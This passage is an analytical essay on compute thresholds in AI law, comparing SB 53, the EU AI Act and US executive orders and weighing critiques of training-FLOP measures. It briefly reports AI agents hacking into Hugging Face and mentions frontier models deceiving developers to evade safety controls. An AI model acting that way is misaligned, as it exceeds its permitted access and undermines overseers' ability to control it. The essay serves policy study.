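A year earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had proposed government monitoring of compute in 2021, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. Anthropic's support for $10^{25}$ is partly at odds with the accusation, because the change would bring more of its own models under the rules. The change would still help Anthropic if the rules cost its rivals more.

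The burden a low compute threshold imposes depends on the duties attached to it. In September 2026, Anthropic's federal affairs lead, Anthony Cimino, defended a leaked draft bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces his account. Cimino said the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, with an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. Under an arrangement like that, a compute threshold would decide only which models get examined, so a harmless model above a low threshold would be examined but could still be released.

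### California's review

SB 53, California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, requires the state to reconsider the law's definitions. The California Department of Technology must report to the legislature after considering whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

A decaying threshold could meet the first two requirements if the state published the number for each year in advance. A relative threshold does worse, since a developer would have to guess how large its rivals' runs will be. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the 2025 report that Governor Newsom commissioned recommended thresholds that the state can update and that are also based on benchmark performance, the number of commercial users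 and the level of risk. Those criteria would catch an efficient model that a FLOP count misses, but developers would know some of them only after release.

A separate state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November 2026. It is not binding, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom's summary, as printed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), lists independent testing, emergency shutdowns and a power to limit the use of AI to develop better AI, but no new compute threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that one recommendation would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That figure covers a company's research as a whole, so a more efficient training algorithm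 would not exempt a developer from the rule.

The hacking incidents that prompted the report are a poor argument for a lower compute threshold. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires reports only of incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law*), so a compute threshold of $10^{25}$ would not have made this one reportable.

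Compute could matter for one kind of incident. According to National Law Review, reportable incidents also include a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A model trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP is not a frontier model under SB 53, so the same behaviour in one of the smaller Claude models would not be reportable on that ground.

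## 2023: the objection that size says little about harm

A lower threshold would bring efficient models back within the law, but it would not satisfy critics who thought training compute was the wrong thing to measure. In 2023 they made three claims that people often treat as one. They argued that small or narrow models can do serious harm, that most harm depends much more on what people do with a model than on how a developer built it, and that a rule based on size favours the largest companies. A person can believe any one of these claims and reject the others, and each implies a different change to the law.

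### Licences and the largest companies

On 10 June 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued against allowing only licensed companies to build the most advanced models, an idea they also saw behind the pause letter.

They thought malicious developers would train without a licence, so governments would have to monitor data centres, and more of them each year as training became cheaper. Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which was trained on 384 A100 chips in 60 days. They estimated the cost at under $1 million. At the 30 to 50 per cent utilisation typical of large runs, the training used between $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ and $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about the same as GPT-3 and several hundred times less than $10^{26}$.

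Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that requiring a licence only above a compute threshold was perhaps more feasible, but they still objected, mainly on grounds of cost and enforcement. They expected the requirement to work for a few years at most, because the cost of any given capability would keep falling until too many people could afford it.

The objection focused on the harms of many people depending on the same few models. If thousands of apps run on one model, a single security flaw in it exposes all of them. A job applicant might be rejected by every employer that uses the same screening model. A few companies would decide what chatbots may say, might sway the opinions of the people who talk to them, and could dismiss outside critics as uninformed. These harms grow with the number of people who depend on a model, which a FLOP count does not measure.

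A month later, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made a broader case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). The essay responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper he had read before its release. It began as a "red team" review, an attempt to find the weaknesses in a plan. Howard thanked Shavit, one of the white paper's contributors, for helping him strengthen the criticism.

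Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore end up banning direct access to the model and allowing only a controlled service, such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still study the full model, retrain it and use it to build the next one, so they pull further ahead of everyone outside. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he argued, no society can safely live with such a gap. Outsiders would have every reason to steal the model or train their own, and he thought hundreds of companies could afford the $100 million or so this would take. If AI doesn't become that powerful, the rules would be unnecessary and might protect a few firms from competition.

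This is a strong objection to licences but a weaker one to thresholds. The proposed threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would have exempted Falcon's developer and everyone smaller. It could have hurt only companies trying to catch up with the leaders by training models as large as theirs. Such a company can probably pay for safety tests, but a licensing board could still refuse it permission. The objection is much weaker when companies that cross the threshold only have to report and run tests.

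Anderljung and colleagues listed centralisation and regulatory capture among the possible harms of their proposal. They suggested pairing any licences with powers to stop abuses of market dominance and with government support for wide access to low-risk systems.

*Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that it might be prudent not to release potentially dangerous models openly until there was a safe way of doing so. Howard pointed out that an open model could never meet that standard, even if its developer had trained it exactly like an approved closed one, because anybody could retrain it afterwards. Such a rule would prohibit open models at the frontier, however rich or careful the developer was.

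### Rules on use

Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI rather than how they develop it. A model only turns some numbers into other numbers, he argued, so it can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. He favoured liability for people who misuse models, strict rules for high-risk applications such as medicine, and mandatory disclosure when a company connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. He also wanted governments to secure the infrastructure itself. If people could use benchtop DNA printers to make dangerous pathogens, for example, he thought securing every printer would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

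Anderljung and colleagues accepted much of the objection's premise, writing that the harm an AI model does may depend almost entirely on context that its developer can't see. Someone can use the same image model to alter a photograph of a person for an art project, with that person's consent, or to harass that person. But they thought rules on use would work mainly for users that a regulator can identify, such as hospitals, because criminals and hostile governments will not apply for approval. And if a model has dangerous abilities that nobody expected, officials can't know beforehand which uses to restrict.

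Howard's claim that models are easy to steal and cost nothing to copy also creates a difficulty for his position. A rule that applies only to use may take effect after a thief already has the model, when all a government can do is try to find and punish whoever uses it. Howard answered that restricting access makes theft more attractive, and that society would be safer if the best security and biology researchers could all work with the full models. His answer depends on whether powerful AI helps defenders more than attackers, which Anderljung and colleagues listed as an open question.

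Other critics shared some of Howard's doubts but rejected his remedy. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) called it "myopic" to put every burden on the companies that build applications, because the model's developer often has the bargaining power to dictate the contract. It recommended two tiers for the AI Act, one with disclosure duties for all foundation models and another for high-impact models.

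Narayanan and Kapoor later moved closer to Howard's position, arguing that safety is not a property of a model, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024). On that view, no measurement of the model alone, whether of its compute or its capabilities, can show how dangerous it is.

### Stanford's case against compute as the only test

The fullest criticism of using compute as the measure came in November 2023, while EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act. *Drawing Lines*, which Rishi Bommasani wrote for Stanford CRFM, compared four bases for deciding which foundation models deserve more scrutiny: the developer, the resources used in training, evaluation results, and the model's effect on society.

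Bommasani rejected developer size as a criterion for deciding which models to regulate. Some of the most influential models came from start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a giant company might build a narrow model for a minor part of its business. He found evaluations promising but immature, although his own centre had designed HELM, a well-known benchmark.

He accepted that compute is measurable and that a developer can estimate it before training. But nobody had shown that it reliably predicts how a model does on tests of risk, let alone how the model affects society. He thought this was unavoidable, because compute measures what goes into a model, and harm also depends on how the developer distributes the model.

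His example was Stable Diffusion, an image model that people had used to make pornography. Image models take far less compute than leading language models, so a threshold high enough to select only the most notable language models would probably miss every image model, and lowering it to include Stable Diffusion would also cover a great many language models that nobody was worried about.

Bommasani preferred to sort models by demonstrated impact, much as the Digital Services Act sorts platforms by their number of users. Counting a foundation model's users is harder, because people mostly reach it through other companies' products. He suggested requiring each entry in the AI Act's planned public database of high-risk systems to name any foundation model the system relied on. Officials could then see, for example, that forty recruitment tools relied on one model and none on another. He admitted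 that this would work only after a model had been on sale for some time, and that it would miss uses outside the high-risk categories.

Counting applications would also miss the danger that most worried Anderljung and colleagues, a rare disaster made possible by a model's new ability. A model that helps one terrorist group make a pathogen might have a single relevant user. Bommasani was mostly concerned with harms that spread as a product spreads, such as deepfakes and market concentration, and the number of applications or users is a reasonable guide to those. Much of the disagreement over compute comes from different views about which harms a law should address, which better measurement can't resolve.

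### Forty thousand molecules

The best-known example of a small model with dangerous abilities is the drug-discovery experiment that the Future of Life Institute's staff had cited in their defence of the pause letter. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how the organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about the misuse of AI. Its researchers said the thought "had never previously struck us".

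Researchers made a single change to software that designs drug candidates, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent so lethal that a few salt-sized grains can kill. The software predicted that some of the new molecules would be even more toxic.

Nobody made any of the molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, argues that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a tool, but did not establish that these molecules were toxic. According to the review, the computation took less than six hours.

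A compute threshold does nothing here. Suppose, generously, that the company had used 1,000 A100 chips at their full advertised speed for all six hours:

$$1{,}000 \times (3.12 \times 10^{14}) \times 21{,}600 \approx 6.7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The total for 1,000 A100s, $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, is about 15,000 times less than $10^{26}$ and 15 times less than $10^{23}$, the lower threshold that the 2023 executive order set for biological models. It excludes the compute the company had already used to train the software, but a drug-design tool would have needed enormous training to make up the difference. With one A100, the total would be $6.7 \times 10^{18}$, slightly less than Google used to train the original Transformer in 2017. A threshold low enough to include the run would therefore cover models that students now train as exercises.

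The executive order's biological threshold would have missed the software anyway, because nerve agents are small chemical molecules and not biological sequences.

Anderljung and colleagues cited the experiment but still excluded narrow models from their definition. They argued that a developer who builds a model to find the most toxic compounds intends the harm, or at least foresees it, so laws on weapons and other crimes should already apply. Where those laws don't apply, they called it urgent to amend them. The developer of a general model might not know that it can design a poison, so its regulation has to begin with finding out whether it can. A foundation model that somebody could adapt to a narrow danger would still count as frontier AI under their definition.

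This division makes sense for someone who sets out to build a poison designer, but the drug company had spent many years building a useful tool, and making it dangerous took only a small change and an afternoon. A law against making chemical weapons applies to a person who makes that change with bad intentions, but it puts no duty on the developer of the original tool, who intends no harm and may never have thought about misuse.

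The gap is probably easier to close by regulating the companies that synthesize chemicals than by regulating the model. A list of 40,000 molecules is only dangerous if someone can make them, and the researchers warned that many companies offer chemical synthesis with "few if any checks". Rules for those companies would work whatever software had designed the molecule. Howard recommended this kind of control over sensitive facilities. The researchers also proposed that developers let outsiders use such models through a controlled online interface, release code and data on request, and set up a hotline for reporting anyone working on toxic molecules for non-medical purposes.

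### Training a released model further

The white paper's definition intentionally excluded narrow models. General models below the threshold were a bigger problem for its supporters, because other people can improve them after release.

Anderljung and colleagues gave an example of how quickly this happens. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and offered the weights to approved researchers. Within a week people had posted them on several websites. The next month a Stanford team trained LLaMA further on text that an OpenAI model had written, producing Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT, for less than $600. The team later took Alpaca offline because of its cost and safety concerns, but left up the instructions for making it.

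Training of this kind hardly changes the FLOP total. If a developer releases a model trained with $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, somebody else would have to add another $2 \times 10^{25}$ to reach $10^{26}$, which few people could afford. Anderljung and colleagues worried about that case and suggested some minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold. With a threshold of $10^{26}$, the requirements would start at $10^{25}$ or $10^{24}$ FLOP. But they still would not have covered Alpaca, and they would burden the open developers whom Howard was defending.

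Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, looked for gaps in the laws of 2023 and 2024. They found that the executive order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a developer could train a model to just below the threshold, then continue training and call it fine-tuning. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, because there was evidence that fine-tuning with 14.4 per cent had produced a general improvement of about 2 per cent. A model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would then exceed the threshold if its developer added slightly more than 15 per cent.

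They examined three other ways to get more from less training, and proposed an allowance for each:

| Technique | How it saves training compute | Suggested allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Model reuse | An existing model teaches a new one or gives it a head start | Up to about 10 times |
| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model and carries on, instead of starting again | A saving of 20 to 76 per cent |
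| Extra inference | The model does much more computation for each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more inference for about 100 times less training |

The inference row poses the most difficulty for regulators. A developer could train a model with $10^{24}$ FLOP, far below the European threshold, and get roughly the performance of a $10^{26}$ model by spending several hundred times as much on each answer. That would be too expensive for a service with millions of customers, but it might be worthwhile for someone who needs only a few answers, such as a working attack on one network.

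Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. The allowances would also make the threshold less simple. A distilled model trained with $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP might count as $2 \times 10^{25}$, and its developer could reasonably ask why the multiplier was ten and not three, which is the sort of dispute that advocates had chosen compute partly to avoid.

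### Cheap improvements after training

The most systematic evidence on this point came in December 2023, when Davidson, Denain and colleagues released *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The paper collected published results on techniques that improve an already trained model. Some give the model tools, such as a search engine. Others reword the request, organise several copies of the model into a team, choose the best of many answers, or fine-tune the model on better data.

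The techniques improve different tests, so the researchers converted each gain into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a developer trains a model with $C$ FLOP and then improves it. If an unimproved model would need $C'$ FLOP to do as well, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

The gain from fine-tuning can be expressed as the increase in training compute that would produce the same improvement. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Most published results allow only a minimum estimate like this.

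| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as share of training compute | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use tools | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
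| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Same |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% | Same |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human examples and ratings | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Same |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the one-off compute they required was typically below 1 per cent of that used in the original training. A model trained with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is just under the European threshold, and adding 1 per cent would bring its official total to only $8.08 \times 10^{24}$, still under the threshold. With a gain of 5, however, it would perform on some tasks like a model trained with $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is well over the threshold.

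Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain usually applies to one kind of task, whereas more pre-training tends to help with everything, and InstructGPT shows how large this difference can be. Nobody knew how much the gains would add up when developers combined techniques. Davidson and colleagues also noted that many techniques work only on large enough models, and that chain-of-thought prompting usually helps bigger models more. This is a point in favour of thresholds, because it suggests that the largest models also gain the most from later improvements.

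The cost of a technique matters more to a regulator than any single estimate. For a model like GPT-4, 0.01 per cent of the original training cost is about $5,000. Thousands of companies and many individuals could apply a technique at that price to a model they can fine-tune, and a law that applies only to the original developer would not cover them.

Davidson and colleagues suggested a *safety buffer*, meaning that developers should apply protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider hazardous. If testers believe a model becomes dangerous once it solves half of a set of laboratory problems, the safeguards might begin at a quarter, because a later technique could raise its score to half. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed that developers regularly repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment, for instance every three months, to account for new techniques,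 and that they be able to withdraw a model quickly. Both measures need somebody in control of the model, so neither works once its weights are public.

### The reply that a threshold is only a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds did not claim that size measures harm. The white paper presented its proposals as one part of a wider set of policies, aimed at a resource-intensive subset of AI work, and said governments should also urgently address the risks of existing systems. Heim and Koessler concluded in 2024 that thresholds were "one tool among many", and called the argument over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided". On this view, compute thresholds were not meant to catch cases like Stable Diffusion or the toxic molecules.

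Sara Hooker's critique is harder to answer with that reply. Hooker, then at the research lab Cohere For AI, was a listed author of the 2023 white paper. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), she called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. She also objected, in a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, that thresholds completely ignore improvements that add nothing to training FLOP. Her two papers don't necessarily conflict, since the white paper's contributors did not all endorse every claim in it.

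The reply that the threshold is only a first filter works well for harmless models that cross it, since their developers face only some tests and paperwork. It does not answer Hooker's objection, which is about dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Missing one of these is worse, because it gets no further scrutiny. Using the threshold as a filter makes such misses more important, because every later stage depends on the first selection.

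The performance effect that Pilz, Heim and Brown described partly answers her objection. Large developers can use cheap improvements too, so new abilities should still appear first in the largest runs. But a fixed threshold won't cover the smaller models that later gain those abilities.

Heim and Koessler recommended more research on *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for the efficiency of the algorithms, and on combining compute with evaluations or numbers of users. Effective compute would meet much of Hooker's objection, but calculating it requires an estimate for each improvement, and Davidson and colleagues' table shows how rough such estimates are.

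The record of the first two thresholds doesn't settle the matter. The executive order's figure of $10^{26}$ was provisional, to apply until the Commerce Secretary defined better technical conditions. Pistillo and Villalobos checked Epoch AI's list of models on 30 December 2024, a few weeks before President Trump revoked the order, and found no known model above that figure. About 20 appeared to be above the European one. The American threshold had apparently covered no one, which spared developers a burden but also meant the government learned nothing about any model through it. If Kumar and Manning's forecasts are right, a fixed threshold may cover too few models at first and too many later.

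### How the laws combined compute with other tests

Bommasani had allowed for hybrid laws that use compute alongside other criteria, and lawmakers mostly chose that approach. How a law joins its criteria matters as much as which ones it includes. A law that covers any model meeting at least one test catches more models, which helps with the objection that small models can be dangerous. If a model must meet every test, the law catches fewer, which helps with the objection about burdens on smaller companies.

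The 2023 executive order covered models that crossed either a general compute threshold or a threshold for biological models that was a thousand times lower. Having two thresholds partly answers Bommasani's complaint that one number can't suit every type of model. But a separate threshold helps only with dangers that someone has foreseen and can describe by the type of training data.

The EU's AI Act goes further by letting officials also use benchmarks and other technical tools to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities. Training compute above $10^{25}$ FLOP creates only a presumption that it does. The company must then show that its model is not a systemic risk, while the Commission has to make the case for any model below the threshold.

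This is the best of the legal answers to Hooker, at least on paper, because it allows a small model with unusual abilities to be regulated. Its weakness is that EU officials have to notice the model first, since providers must report a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations but not one trained with $5 \times 10^{24}$. Sandra Wachter warned in a 2024 law-review article, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, that the threshold encourages providers to optimise models to stay below it without making them any less dangerous.

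A group of Chinese legal scholars proposed a looser mix of criteria in March 2024. Their draft law singled out foundation models that reach a certain level of compute, parameters or "scale of use". Scale of use is close to the measure of impact that Bommasani wanted.

California's SB 53 instead reserves its strictest duties for developers that pass both a compute threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP and a $500 million revenue test. Bommasani had rejected company size as a sign of which models matter, and revenue doesn't show how dangerous a model is. California uses it to decide which developers can afford to comply. This addresses the concern about smaller companies that Howard and others had raised, but not concerns about small models.

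The table applies the three laws to three models. The second and third are invented.

| Model | Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug-discovery software | Outside | Outside, because it is not general-purpose | Outside |
| A language model trained with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that performs as well as the leaders | Outside | Inside only if the Commission designates it | Outside |
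| A language model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP by a company with $50 million in revenue | Developer must report | Inside, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Transparency and incident reports, but no published safety framework |

The drug-discovery software is outside all three laws, as Anderljung and colleagues intended. They rely on other laws to deal with it, but in 2022 its developers thought the checks on making toxic chemicals were poor. The three laws differ most clearly on the efficient language model. Of the three, only the European law can cover it, and only if officials decide that it should. Executive Order 14409, which uses cyber tests instead of compute, could in principle cover it too, if it were good enough at hacking.
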